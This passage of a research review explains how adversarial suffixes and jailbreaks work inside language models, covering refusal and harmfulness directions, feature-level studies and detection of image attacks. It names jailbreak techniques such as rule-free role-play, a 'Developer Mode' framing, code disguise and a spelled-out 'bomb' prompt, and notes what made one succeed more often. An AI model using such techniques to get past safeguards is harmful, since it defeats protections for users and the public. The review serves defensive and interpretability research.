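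Ben-Tov and colleagues acknowledge that the attention account is incomplete. They measured how much the suffix contributes but not what it contributes, and they leave the link to directions such as refusal for later work. They also don't explain why one string of fragments draws so much attention when a random string of the same length does not.

### Why some suffixes work on other requests and models

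Suffixes transfer, as image attacks do. In *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (2025), Ball, Hasrati and colleagues tried to predict when this happens. For each of four models, they generated 100 suffixes for each of 100 harmful requests, then tried every suffix on the other 99 requests, which gave 990,000 combinations per model. Some suffixes failed on the request they were made for but worked on others.

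Similarity of meaning between two requests had little to do with whether a suffix made for one worked on the other. By itself, it explained at most 4.8% of the variation in success, whether the researchers measured it with the model's own activations or with a separate program.

The other measures all involve the refusal direction. The first row of the table is how strongly the request activates that direction without any suffix. The "push" is how far the suffix moves the activation back along the direction, and the "sideways shift" is how far it moves the activation in all other directions. Each number is the effect of a typical difference (one standard deviation) on the log of the odds that the jailbreak works, with the other measures at their averages:

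| | Qwen2.5-3B | Vicuna-13B | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request's refusal activation | −1.29 | −4.85 | −1.38 | −0.18 (not significant) |
| Push away from refusal | 3.05 | 3.45 | 3.61 | 1.06 |
| Sideways shift | 0.29 | −0.78 | −0.28 | 0.53 |

A typical increase in the push multiplied the odds of success by about 37 on Llama 2 and by about 3 on Llama 3.2. Together, the measures explained 19% of the variation on Llama 3.2 and 50% to 69% on the other three models.

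These strong correlations explain less than they seem to. Ball and colleagues measured the push and checked for a jailbreak on the same model and request. Since the refusal direction controls refusal, a model whose refusal activation has dropped is likely to comply, whatever caused the drop. The result confirms that successful suffixes act through the refusal direction, but it doesn't explain why a string that does this for one request also does it for another.

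Their causal experiments showed only small effects. When they rephrased the requests, versions that activated the refusal direction more strongly were harder to jailbreak, but the correlation was only −0.08 on Qwen and −0.18 on Llama 3.2. Changing the search to favour a larger push raised the success rate slightly at moderate settings and lowered it at strong ones, and success stayed rare throughout.

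Suffixes made on Llama 3.2 worked on Qwen more often than the reverse. The same measures predicted success from Llama to Qwen, but there were too few successes from Qwen to Llama to find any pattern.

*Towards Understanding the Robustness of Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) offers another clue about transfer by comparing lists of the sparse autoencoder features that each suffix activates most. The average overlap, measured as the number of features on both lists divided by the number on either, was 0.36 between suffixes from different source models and 0.09 between suffixes and random text. If the lists are equally long, two suffixes share roughly half their listed features, while a suffix and a random text share about a sixth. The paper concludes that the searches for suffixes arrive at a common set of features. Some of those features might simply respond to the odd kind of text they produce,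 and have nothing to do with jailbreaking.

### Garbled prompts that stand in for ordinary ones

None of this shows whether the strings have meaning for a model in the way a sentence does. Several groups have studied this question using harmless prompts.

Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023), in *Prompts have evil twins*, took 100 ordinary instructions and had the chatbot Vicuna answer each one 100 times. They then used the GCG search to find another prompt that makes the same answers as likely as possible. They measured the difference between the original prompt $p^*$ and its replacement $p$ with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which averages over the original's answers $d$:

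$$d_{KL}(p^* \| p) = \mathbb{E}_{d \sim p^*}\left[\log P(d \mid p^*) - \log P(d \mid p)\right]$$

For the prompt "Name two ways to aerate soil", the search produced "Argaacter aerate soil kar két waysierno", with a divergence of 3.7. This means a typical answer to the original prompt is about 40 times less likely under the garbled one. GPT-4, which had to guess the prompt from the answers, suggested "How can I aerate soil in my garden?", with a divergence of 19.4, which makes a typical answer about 270 million times less likely than under the original.

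This doesn't mean the garbled prompt expresses the idea better. GPT-4's version leaves out "two ways", and any rewording of a question changes the exact wording of the answers, which the divergence penalises heavily. The search also did better when it started from GPT-4's suggestion. Its result then beat that suggestion on 92% of the instructions, compared with only 54% when it started from arbitrary tokens. Still, the garbled prompts worked on models that were not used in the search. GPT-4, acting as judge, gave the top mark for a faithful answer to 75 of 100 responses from Gemini Pro, 62 from GPT-4 itself and 36 from Claude 3 Haiku.

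The garbled prompt in the example contains readable words, "aerate soil", but the strange fragments in such prompts seem to matter too. When Melamed and colleagues replaced single tokens with a placeholder for an unknown word, the output of most models changed more for garbled prompts than for ordinary ones.

Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues (2024), in *Evil twins are not that evil*, reached a more moderate conclusion by trying many replacements. They found 208 ten-token prompts that each made the model Pythia-6.9B produce a particular sentence. They could shorten 73% of the prompts without changing the output, removing about a fifth of all the tokens. They then tried 10,000 common tokens in each remaining position and found that about three quarters of the tokens had at least one substitute that left the output unchanged. Some had hundreds of unrelated substitutes and apparently served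 as filler, while others could be replaced only by something related, such as "Iran" for "Tehran". The last token mattered most, and it usually led into the output as naturally as in ordinary English.

These prompts were also partly readable after the fact. The four researchers marked which tokens looked important, and those tokens had a median of 2 substitutes, compared with 15 for the rest. However, the researchers could see the model's output while they marked. Like the volunteers who chose among possible labels for an image, they were recognising a connection, which is easier than predicting what a string will do.

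Ordinary prompts behaved much the same way. The researchers could delete 61% of the tokens from passages of Wikipedia without changing how the model continued them. Garbled prompts may therefore work because models already rely on a few key words and the last token. But most models in the study had no chat training. On the one that did, a version of OLMo, only 27% of the garbled prompts could lose even one token. Jailbreak suffixes target chat-trained models, so they may contain less filler than the Pythia results suggest.

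### Training on instructions no one can read

Duan, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs*, come closest to repeating the image relabelling experiment in text. Their search starts from a sentence with its words shuffled and symbols inserted, and changes tokens until two models can reproduce the original sentence from the result. They then gave other models the scrambled text with a question in plain English. One set of texts stated facts about invented companies and people, so that a model couldn't answer from memory, and the other contained easy arithmetic problems. These are the average scores of five models that had no part in the search:

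| Text before the question | Invented facts | Easy arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 98% | 88% |
| Words shuffled, symbols inserted | 54% | 27% |
| After the search | 80% | 54% |

The search evidently adds something models can use that shuffling alone doesn't. This may largely be hints about which words belong together, because the original words are still there. Performance was much worse when Duan and colleagues prevented the search from using the original words. They also found that these words influenced the model's activations most, and that inner layers partly restored their order. No one tested people on the same puzzles, so we can't say how far ahead the models are.

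One of the paper's comparisons is misleading. Deleting the least influential 30% of the tokens from the arithmetic problems left text that is easier to read, and models did far worse on it (12% to 25%) than on the scrambled versions. But in the printed example, the deletion removed a number needed for the answer, so a person would fail on that text too.

For the training experiment, they took 1,000 pairs of instructions and answers, replaced every instruction with an unreadable version, and left the answers alone. Three models trained on these pairs were then compared with models trained on the readable pairs. A judge preferred the unreadable-trained models' answers to ordinary instructions 49.7% of the time, which is practically a tie. On a broader set of tests, Duan and colleagues also tried random tokens and no instructions at all:

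| Instructions in training | Llama-3-8B | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readable | 55.7% | 60.5% | 76.0% |
| Unreadable | 54.7% | 60.5% | 74.8% |
| None | 51.6% | 58.2% | 63.1% |
| Random tokens | 49.9% | 52.6% | 62.7% |

The two smaller models did almost as well with no instructions, so the scrambled text explains little of what they gained or kept. The gap of nearly 12 points on the largest model is stronger evidence.

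Models trained on scrambled arithmetic problems solved 31.8% of new scrambled problems, compared with 20.6% for models trained on the readable versions. This result is harder to explain by leftover words alone. Scrambled texts must share something a model can learn, even if it is only which kinds of token to ignore.

### Suffixes that bring a style with them

The strings in these experiments are not jailbreaks, and the search selected them for preserving a meaning. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Unleashing the Unseen*, looked for meaning in suffixes that do defeat refusals. They first built suffixes from harmless material. They had a model rewrite its answers to 1,000 harmless prompts as poems or as point-by-point lists, and searched for a suffix that would produce each style. They then added the suffixes to harmless prompts, to see whether the style appeared, and to 520 harmful requests:

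| Model and style | Harmless answers in that style | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, poem | 87.2% | 0.0% |
| Llama 2 7B, list | 86.8% | 67.8% |
| Mistral 7B, poem | 74.2% | 66.8% |
| Mistral 7B, list | 88.6% | 88.3% |

So a suffix that no one designed as an attack can work as one because of a recognizable style, such as a list. The list style seems to matter even without a suffix. When Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on harmless answers in list form, it complied with 72.7% of harmful requests, compared with 4.9% after fine-tuning on poems. They suspect this is connected to the step-by-step form that harmful answers often take.

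They then worked in the other direction, using harmful requests and answers to find suffixes and adding those suffixes to harmless prompts. Some suffixes gave the answers a recognisable style, such as bullet points, constant repetition or the look of a simple computer program. Others had no effect that the researchers could recognise, and they don't report how many of each kind they found.

A suffix can also have a recognisable style without working through that style. The poem suffix reliably produced poems on Llama 2 but never produced a jailbreak. One suffix associated with storytelling succeeded on 93.5% of harmful requests but turned only about a quarter of harmless answers into stories, so most of its effect on refusal probably came from something other than the style.

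### Where the comparison with images breaks down

In the relabelling experiment, a network could learn to do well on real pictures only from the perturbations. Duan and colleagues' scrambled instructions, however, contain many of the original words, which point to the right answer. Their models had also been trained on enormous amounts of ordinary text before the experiment, whereas the image networks started from scratch.

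A closer equivalent would use articles about cooking and sport. A researcher would append to each cooking article an unreadable string that makes an existing classifier answer "sport", label the article "sport", do the reverse with the sport articles, and train a new classifier on the results. If the new classifier then sorted ordinary articles correctly, the strings would have to contain something that predicts an article's topic. Neither Duan and colleagues nor Zhao and colleagues ran a test like this. For refusals, it is hard even to say what the predictive pattern would be, since strings like these rarely occur in the text models learn from.

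The idea of a small perturbation budget doesn't carry over from images to text either. An attacker can change a pixel by one brightness level out of 255 but can't change a token by a similarly small amount, and anyone can see an added suffix. Researchers can't rely on the change being small, but they can still assume that refusal is the correct response because the harmful request remains in plain view. A 20-token limit on the suffix would still leave room to ask for the answer as a scene from a novel, so a non-robust feature can be one that anyone can name, as with the handwritten notes that fooled CLIP.

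Zhao and colleagues also tried replacing the suffix's tokens with arbitrary lists of numbers, which an attacker can adjust gradually, like pixels. On Llama 2, these suffixes succeeded on 99.4% of harmful requests, compared with 67.8% for suffixes made of real tokens. Having to use real text evidently makes the attacker's job harder. But no text corresponds to those numbers, so someone typing into a chatbot couldn't use them.

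## Which internal concepts jailbreaks change

Many jailbreaks are written in plain language, and anyone can describe what they add to a request. An attacker may ask the model to play a character who ignores rules, tell it that it is in a special mode where the rules are off, or try to persuade it. Attackers also disguise requests by having a second language model reword them until they sound innocent, writing them as computer code, hiding the key word in a puzzle, or moving gradually from a harmless topic to a harmful one. An attacker can also leave the request unchanged and tell the model how to begin its answer.

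A given jailbreak trick usually fails, so describing it doesn't explain why the model complied when it worked. In *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2024) applied 35 methods to 300 harmful requests and tested five open models. The median method's success rate ranged from 2% to 26%, depending on the model. Researchers have to look at the models' activations to find out what the successful attempts have in common.

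### Missing the harm, or complying despite it

A jailbroken model may fail to represent the request as harmful. It may represent the request as harmful, but that representation may not lead to a refusal. Or another tendency, such as finishing a sentence it has started, may outweigh the tendency to refuse.

*Understanding Jailbreak Success* (2024) favours the idea that the model fails to recognise the harm. The researchers computed a harmfulness direction and found that, in most models, successful jailbreaks made the activations at the end of the instruction significantly less aligned with it. To check that the direction represented harmfulness, they added it to the activations on harmless questions, and the model refused to answer. But adding the refusal direction from the suffix experiments also makes the model refuse harmless questions, so this check doesn't distinguish a harmfulness direction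 from a refusal direction.

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found a way to tell a model's representation of harmfulness from its representation of refusal. They had noticed that models refuse much less often without the fixed tokens that chat software puts after a user's message, so they compared activations at the last token of the instruction and the last token of the whole prompt. The informative cases were harmful requests that the model had answered and harmless ones that it had refused. At the end of the instruction, activations for the answered harmful requests resembled those for other harmful requests. A few tokens later, at the end of the prompt, they resembled those for harmless requests that the model had answered. Activations for the refused harmless requests resembled those for other harmless requests at the first position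 and those for refused harmful requests at the second.

The difference between the averages for harmful and harmless instructions at the first place gives a harmfulness direction. In Llama 2, its cosine with the refusal direction is only about 0.1, so the two are nearly perpendicular. Adding either one to a harmless instruction makes the model refuse. To separate their effects, Zhao and colleagues asked the model whether a request could cause harm, and told it to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise:

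| Request in the question | Unchanged | Harmfulness direction | Refusal direction added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making a cake | No | Certainly (direction added) | No |
| Making a bomb | Certainly | No (direction subtracted) | No |

The harmfulness column is good evidence that the harmfulness direction does more than promote refusal words. Adding this direction to an ordinary request makes the model decline, but adding it here makes the model answer "Certainly", which a direction that only promoted refusal words couldn't do.

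The refusal column is harder to interpret because adding the direction may simply promote negative words whatever the question, and "No" is correct for the cake but wrong for the bomb. In the comments on an online summary of the work, a reader objected that answering "No" isn't refusing anything. The author replied that "refusal direction" is mainly a functional name. The direction promotes the words that models use when they refuse, which may be shallower than declining to answer. Repeating the test with neutral answers, such as "A" and "B", would help show whether the refusal direction also changes the model's judgement of harm.

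Zhao and colleagues found that the refusal signal was low overall for jailbreaks, but the harmfulness signal stayed high for some of them. Fine-tuning a model to accept harmful instructions also left its harmfulness signal mostly unchanged. So at least some jailbroken models comply with requests that are represented as harmful in their activations.

Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, measured both directions for three kinds of successful jailbreak on Llama 3.1 8B, and saw similar patterns on Qwen 2.5 7B:

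| Jailbreak | Harmfulness direction | Refusal direction |
|---|---|---|
| A character without rules | Active | Suppressed |
| Rewording by another model | Suppressed | Active |
| Disguise as computer code | Suppressed | Suppressed |

The role-play result fits a model that represents the harm and complies anyway, and the code result fits one that fails to detect the harm. The rewording result is odd because Chua and colleagues write that successful attacks suppress the refusal direction, yet in their measurements the reworded requests activate it and still succeed. A possible reason is that they measured at layer 27 of 32, where the signal may come too late to have much influence on the answer. They chose that layer because the harmfulness and refusal directions are nearly perpendicular there. The two directions almost coincide around layer 12, so the network doesn't represent harmfulness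 and refusal separately at every layer.

Chua and colleagues also averaged the activations over the first 32 tokens of the model's answers. Answers to the role-play and reworded jailbreaks now looked like other harmful answers, while answers to the code-disguised ones gave a weaker signal. They conclude that the model recognises harmful content while writing it. But they built this second harmfulness direction from the difference between harmful and harmless answers, so almost any harmful answer should register on it, whether or not the model uses the information.

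If jailbreaks succeed because the link between harm and refusal is missing, strengthening that link should help. Chua and colleagues fine-tuned the models so that harmful inputs activate the harm and refusal directions together, and the average success rate of attacks fell by a factor of 4.67 on Llama and 4.75 on Qwen. They also trained the models to write refusals, so the stronger link may not explain the whole drop.

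### One jailbreak followed word by word

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), Anthropic's study of its model Claude 3.5 Haiku, describes a single answer to which all three explanations apply. The jailbreak is a nonsense phrase whose initials spell "bomb", with an instruction to put the letters together and immediately explain how to make one. The model wrote the word, gave a sentence of instructions, then stopped and refused.

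To trace what happened, the researchers replaced parts of the model with a transcoder that had 30 million features. A transcoder is similar to a sparse autoencoder, but it imitates what a layer computes, not just the layer's activations. They drew an attribution graph, which shows how much each active feature strengthened or weakened other features and made the next word more or less likely. Because the graph describes this imitation of the model, they tested its main findings by changing features in Claude itself.

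The graph contained nothing that represented "bomb" before the model wrote the word. Separate features each promoted one or a few letters, and the letters formed the word only in the output. Even after writing it, the model didn't refuse. Two features related to harmful requests were active, but at only about 30% and 10% of the strength they reach when a user asks the question openly. Lindsey and colleagues suspected that the model had not yet connected "bomb" with the instruction to make one. When they activated a "make a bomb" feature on that word, at ten times its later strength, the model could refuse immediately. Activating features for bombs in general never raised the chance of refusal above 6%.

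The model next wrote "To make a bomb", after which its "making a bomb" features were active at about 80% of their usual strength. It still had only about a 5% chance of refusing. Once it had named an ingredient, it almost always finished the sentence or clause, apparently because refusing midway would have been ungrammatical. It then refused at the start of the next sentence. In line with this, the jailbreak worked somewhat better when the prompt also told the model not to use punctuation.

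The researchers then switched off the features that mark a new sentence. When they held the attention patterns fixed, the model mostly refused even more directly, leaving out the "However" it had used before, but it kept complying when they let attention change. The new sentence evidently matters mainly through its effect on attention, which the graphs don't show.

### Restoring a refusal with a few changes

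Three studies from 2026 try to do this kind of work more systematically, on smaller open models: Kumar and Ahuja's *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models*; Das, Chadha and colleagues' *From Concept-Aligned Tokens to Vulnerable Features*; and Wagle, Uddin and colleagues' *Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Jailbreaks via Internal Attribution Graphs*.

| | Kumar and Ahuja | Das and colleagues | Wagle and colleagues |
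|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 3 8B, Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 3 27B | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 2 7B |
| Prompts | Successful jailbreaks from the collection by Kirch and colleagues | 265 harmful requests in 14 categories | 30 attacks, including role-play, special modes and changes of topic |
| Change | Reset features to their values in the refused request | Amplify features linked to harmful words | Switch off features that appear under attack |
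| Features changed | About 6 to 12 on average | 3 in one layer at a time | 3 |
| Effect | Refusal usually returns | More harmful answers | Refusal returns in 0 of 4 cases |
| Baseline | Two older methods, which mostly fail after 20 changes | Answers without amplification | Harmless prompts |

Kumar and Ahuja ask what would have stopped one particular jailbreak. They start from a request that the model refuses and a jailbreak version of it that the model answers, and match each token of the jailbreak to a token of the plain request. They can then reset a single SAE feature at a single token:

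$$\tilde h_j = h_j + v\,v^\top (h_o - h_j)$$

Here $h_j$ is the activation in the jailbreak, $h_o$ is the matching activation in the plain request, and $v$ is the feature's direction, scaled to length one. If the feature's value is 2.0 in the plain request and 0.5 in the jailbreak, the reset adds $1.5v$ to $h_j$, leaving the components perpendicular to $v$ unchanged. The method uses the gradient to estimate which reset would bring the model's predictions for its first word closest to those for the plain request. It makes that reset, then recalculates and repeats.

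On Llama 3.1 8B, six to eight resets in the early layers were enough on average. The other models needed about nine to twelve, mostly in later layers. The two older methods choose all their changes at once and average the gradient over tokens. Kumar and Ahuja's own method performed worse when they used these two shortcuts in it, so the shortcuts probably explain the older methods' poor results.

The main measure can overcount refusals because it counts any answer whose first token matches that of the original refusal. A jailbroken answer can begin with the same word, as when the model opens with "I cannot" and then gives a second, compliant answer. On Llama, 10.0% of the successful jailbreaks started with the same word as the refusal. Kumar and Ahuja therefore also had an automatic grader judge whole answers for 50 of the jailbreaks, and their method still beat the older ones at every layer.

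Kumar and Ahuja closely examined one "Developer Mode" jailbreak that got Llama to explain how to buy firearms illegally. In layer 11, two resets restored the refusal. One raised a feature that is active after harmful requests, and the other lowered a feature that is active after requests to write code. They infer that the jailbreak suppressed a sign of harm and made the request look like harmless programming, which is a clear and plausible explanation.

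The explanation for the same jailbreak in layer 3 is much less clear and took five resets. The first four lowered features for generic text with no obvious pattern, for newsletters and website cookies, and for text about chemical companies (at two different tokens). The last raised a feature that is active on generally harmless questions, and this brought back the refusal. Kumar and Ahuja say they have probably misinterpreted that feature.

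When the researchers matched the tokens of the two instructions at random, the method worked about as well. This surprised them, and they suggest that most tokens of a plainly harmful request carry similar information about safety. If so, the resets may add a general signal to refuse rather than undo the specific effect of "Developer Mode". A long jailbreak must also differ from the plain request in many features. The method picks out the ones that do most to restore a refusal, but the jailbreak may have depended on others.

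### Amplifying and removing features

Das and colleagues instead try to make answers more harmful. They take a harmful request from a public dataset, along with a harmful answer, and have another language model pick out the harmful words in the answer. They turn each word into a direction and look for tokens in the request whose activations point the same way. They then find the SAE features active on those tokens, group features that tend to be active together, and amplify the top three in one layer while the model writes its answer.

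A language model then scored the answers from 1 to 5 for harmfulness. Amplification raised the scores most often in layers 14 to 25. Starting from the single token closest to a harmful word worked about as well as starting from all the matching tokens. Amplifying the same features on harmless rewrites of the requests still had an effect, but a weaker one.

This is evidence that the features can influence how harmful an answer is. It is weaker evidence about jailbreaks, because the study doesn't compare a jailbreak with a plain version of the same request. The researchers count a layer as vulnerable for a given request if the steered answer scores higher than the unsteered one, so some cases may come from ordinary variation in the answers or the scoring. A comparison with unsteered answers also can't show that these particular features matter. A better test would be to also amplify three equally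 active features unrelated to harm and compare the results.

Wagle and colleagues drew attribution graphs for 30 pairs of harmless and attack prompts. Only 4 attacks succeeded. They tested four measures of how the graph changes, and only "path rerouting" was significantly related to success (r = 0.461, p = 0.010). Path rerouting is the average change in the strength of the 20 strongest routes through the harmless prompt's graph. Because the number of suppressed features was unrelated to success, they argue that jailbreaks route around a model's safety features rather than suppress them.

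Their comparison can't support that conclusion. They count a feature as suppressed if it is active on the harmless prompt and much weaker under attack. A feature for dangerous requests should not be active on a question about cooking, so it can't be counted as suppressed. Detecting its suppression would require comparing the jailbreak with the same harmful request asked openly, as Kumar and Ahuja do.

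The correlation also comes mostly from one kind of attack. All the attempts at role-play, special modes and overriding instructions failed. Among ten attacks that led from a harmless topic to a harmful one, the correlation with rerouting was 0.865, but only three succeeded. When Wagle and colleagues ran the analysis on 500 more pairs with unrelated topics, rerouting was zero in every pair because the two graphs had almost nothing in common, so there were no shared routes to measure.

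For each of the four successful attacks, they also switched off the three features the attack activated most, but the model never went back to refusing. Those three features accounted for only about 15% of the new activity, and a very active feature may have little effect on the answer. Kumar and Ahuja chose features by their estimated effect and needed only a handful, so this failure doesn't show that jailbreaks always act through too many features to control.

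### Whether one mechanism covers all jailbreaks

If every jailbreak changed the same concept, a probe trained on some methods should also work on the rest. Kirch and colleagues tested this with 10,800 attempts, which presumably include the 300 plain requests. They trained probes on the activations at the last token of the prompt to predict whether an attempt would succeed. Probes trained on examples of every method were right more than 80% of the time on three models and at least 70% on the other two.

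Kirch and colleagues then trained probes on nine of the ten most successful methods and tested them on the one left out. Average accuracy on that method was typically below 70%, and many probes did worse than guessing. The exception was a Mistral model with no explicit safety training, where the probes transferred better. They conclude that different jailbreaks exploit different features.

Probes may also transfer poorly because they learn to recognize the jailbreak method rather than why it works. Suppose role-play works 90% of the time and code disguises work 5% of the time. A probe can predict success well just by detecting role-play. It will then be useless on a method it has never seen, even if every method succeeds by weakening the same refusal signal. This possibility makes poor transfer weaker evidence that the mechanisms differ, though it is still a serious problem for anyone who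 wants to use such a probe.

But the probes did pick up more than style. When Kirch and colleagues adjusted the activations until a probe predicted a successful jailbreak, the models complied with plain harmful requests nearly twice as often. Adjusting them the other way made the models refuse more. Small neural networks worked better for this than linear probes, which suggests that a single direction captures only part of what makes a jailbreak succeed. Kirch and colleagues also allow that there may be universal features their probes could not find.

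Many jailbreaks may therefore end with a low refusal signal, but produce it in different ways. Disguising a request can keep the model from recognizing it as harmful, while having the model play a character can keep it from refusing a request it does recognize as harmful. The reworded requests in the study by Chua and colleagues are an exception to this pattern of low refusal signals. How a jailbreak works may also depend on the kind of harm involved. Zhao and colleagues found that harmfulness directions differ between kinds of harm, while refusal directions are more alike. Lindsey and colleagues likewise found features for particular dangers that feed into more general features for harmful requests.

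### Whether the labels predict new cases

A label such as "harmful request" explains more about a jailbreak if researchers chose it before seeing the result and can use it to predict what will happen with a different prompt. Otherwise, it is easy to look at a list of active features and find an explanation that fits.

Lindsey and colleagues chose their feature labels before measuring the effects of changing the features, though they had already picked the bomb example because it looked interesting. A better test came from a prompt they left out of the paper, described by Chen and Lindsey (2025) in *Circuits Updates*. It spells "bomb" with spaces between the letters, and Claude refuses it. The researchers had expected this prompt to fall halfway between the plain request and the successful jailbreak, but its graph showed no features for *making* a bomb and hardly any influence from the word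 "make". If the graph was right, Claude should also refuse a question about how to detect a bomb, with the word still spaced out. It did, although the question is harmless, and it replied as if the user had asked how to create one. When the researchers hid the word in the nonsense phrase instead, Claude answered the question about detection in full.

The researchers wouldn't have thought of this test without the graph, but the graph didn't show why Claude refuses the spaced-out word. Most of the input to the "harmful request" features came from error nodes, which stand for whatever the transcoder fails to reproduce. Chen and Lindsey guess that Claude refuses because the spelling resembles jailbreaks from its training, but they found no feature that would confirm this.

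They also found that labels based on the public collection of example texts can be too narrow. In those examples, one feature seemed to be about making bombs. When they tried more varied prompts, a username containing "bomb" activated it more strongly than the question "How to make a bomb" did (114.9% of the highest value in the public examples, compared with 89.3%). A question about slang also activated it more strongly than the bomb question did.

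Kumar and Ahuja took their labels from a similar public database, and their explanation of the "Developer Mode" jailbreak has not yet been used to predict anything, though it could be. If the jailbreak works by making a request look like programming, raising the code feature on a plainly worded harmful request should make Llama more likely to comply. Lowering it should also stop other "Developer Mode" prompts from working. Das and colleagues start their search for features from harmful words, so the link they find to harm is partly a result of their method.

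Even good labels cover only part of what a model does. Wagle and colleagues measured how far their transcoders' predictions diverged from the real Llama's. The divergence was 0.0014 with a correction for everything the features missed and 46.96 without it, so the features alone imitated the model very poorly. Lindsey and colleagues report that their far larger transcoder gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even for those prompts they could explain only a small fraction of the mechanism.

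## What each account predicts for detection, and the record on images

A defender can sometimes detect an attack without being able to explain it. Suppose a phone unlocks when a network recognises its owner's face, and a thief holds up an altered photograph of someone else. One kind of detector checks for signs of tampering, such as activations that ordinary photographs never produce. Another checks for the dangerous outcome itself, in this case that the phone is about to unlock for a stranger, whatever the cause.

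A tampering detector and an outcome detector can disagree. A tampering detector might flag a harmless photograph of the owner because an app had left an odd pattern in it, and it would miss a stranger who looks like the owner. An outcome detector should get both cases right, but it needs its own way of telling who is in the picture, and if that method were reliable, the phone could use it to recognize the owner. This is probably why image detectors mostly check for tampering. Checking for dangerous content makes more sense for language models, because bomb instructions are dangerous however the user obtained them, while an image label such as "ship" is harmless in itself and only wrong if the picture shows something else.

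### What a detector should find

If attacks reverse patterns that predict the label, an attacked picture may produce the same activations as a real member of the wrong class. In the earlier example with one coarse and one fine coordinate, the fine coordinate determines nearly every answer, and an attacker can shift it to the value typical of the other class. Only the coarse coordinate then reveals the attack, because it is typically two standard deviations from the value expected for the new label. A detector that flags anything at least that far off would catch half of the attacks and wrongly flag 2.3% of ordinary points. Such a detector needs a second reading, based on features that are harder to move and closer to what people use, to compare with the network's answer.

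If attacks are adversarial bugs, the model's answer should change when the defender alters the picture slightly. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* found that this happens with bugs built on purpose but rarely with ordinary PGD attacks. According to the paper, the check works only if training included the same kinds of alteration, and it depends heavily on how strong the alterations are.

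The interference account predicts that an attacked picture activates unusually many features, or features that rarely occur together, such as traces of brick, moss and teeth. If an attack uses a nameable concept, a defender can watch for that concept. A printed word on a photograph is easy to find, but a detector that flagged all writing would also flag ordinary photographs of shop fronts. It would have to check whether the word conflicts with the object shown.

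| How the attack works | What a detector should find | Tested on images? |
|---|---|---|
| Useful non-robust features | Activations typical of the wrong class, in conflict with a more human-like reading | Yes, for face recognition, with disputed results |
| Adversarial bugs | An answer that changes after a small flip or crop | Yes, and true mainly of bugs built on purpose |
| Interference | Unusually many active features, or unusual combinations | Partly: in one network the number rises in every layer tested under PGD, most of all in the last, but mainly in the early layers under a one-step attack |
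| Nameable concepts | The added concept itself | Partly: probes can read a misleading word in CLIP, but researchers used them to study the model and not as an alarm |

### Neurons for eyes, noses and mouths

*Attacks Meet Interpretability* (2018) introduced AmI, the best-known attempt to compare a network's answer with a more human-like reading of the image. Tao, Ma and colleagues built AmI for VGG-Face, a face-recognition network. They assumed that the network recognises ordinary faces mostly by parts people can name, and attacked faces mostly by features people can't.

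To find the neurons for a nose, they pasted other people's noses into a photograph and kept the neurons whose activation changed more than the median for their layer. They then pasted the original nose into other people's faces and kept the neurons whose activation changed no more than the median. Neurons that passed both tests counted as nose neurons. Each face part had fewer than 20 such neurons per layer, in layers of 64 to 4,096 neurons.

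Tao and colleagues then made a second version of the network with these neurons strengthened and the others weakened. AmI runs both versions on every photograph and flags it if they identify different people. It caught 94% of attacked photographs on average, across seven kinds of attack, and wrongly flagged 9.91% of ordinary ones. Feature squeezing, an older method that reduces colour depth and smooths the picture, caught 55% and wrongly flagged 23.3%.

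The named neurons may matter less to this result than the design suggests. Weakening the other neurons alone caught between 71% and 99% of each kind of attack, while strengthening the face-part neurons alone caught only 8% and 19% in the two tests that used patches. The weakening step also trims the edges of some layers' activations and stretches the rest to fit, which is much like cropping the picture slightly. AmI may therefore work partly by disturbing the network and checking whether its answer changes, which would fit the bugs account. This should make some attacks easy to catch, such as one Tao and colleagues tested that looks for the smallest change that works and so leaves the picture close to the point where the answer flips back.

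Leaving out the nose neurons hardly changed how many attacks AmI caught but raised false alarms from 9.91% to 27.41%. So the face-part neurons seem mainly to keep the second network accurate on ordinary photographs. Tao and colleagues could have tested this further by strengthening randomly chosen neurons instead.

In *Attacks Meet Interpretability (AmI) Evaluation and Findings*, Ma, Ye and Mehnaz (2023) could reproduce the reported 94% only by tuning one setting separately for each kind of attack, which a defender can't do without knowing the attack in advance. With the default setting, detection of one patch attack was 19% instead of 97%. Adaptive attacks, which are designed around a known defence, have defeated most published detectors, including AmI, although Ma and colleagues dispute the test of AmI.

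### When named concepts become uncertain

*Concept-SAE* (Ding, Chen and colleagues, 2025) also started from things people can name, but it trained the link between names and activations directly. Other AI models labelled each training picture for whether it contained a given concept, such as a beard, and where. Part of a modified sparse autoencoder then learned to predict these labels from a classifier's activations, while the rest was free to learn unnamed features. The autoencoder gives each concept a score between 0 and 1.

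They treated each score as a probability and measured its entropy, which is highest near one half and lowest near 0 or 1. Attacked pictures mostly had higher entropy. In one layer of a vision transformer that classified faces as male or female, the average rose from 0.223 to 0.379. As a detector, entropy reached an AUC of 0.974 on that network and 0.940 on a ResNet-18. AUC is the chance that a random attacked picture scores higher than a random clean one, so guessing gives 0.5. On ImageNet, the AUCs were 0.948 and 0.869. The best of six older methods scored between 0.828 and 0.901 on the same four tests.

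A detector with a high AUC can still miss many attacks. If the scores for clean and attacked pictures follow bell curves of equal width, a detector set to wrongly flag 2% of clean pictures would catch about 76% of attacks at an AUC of 0.974 and about 32% at 0.869.

Entropy can also rise when the network misclassifies an unaltered picture. In the ResNet-18 layer used for detection on ImageNet, average entropy was 0.185 on all unaltered pictures, 0.186 on attacked ones and 0.191 on unaltered ones that the network got wrong. Entropy in that layer seems to indicate network error more than tampering. In the earliest layers of the ImageNet transformer, attacks lowered entropy instead, so whether an attack raises or lowers entropy depends on the layer.

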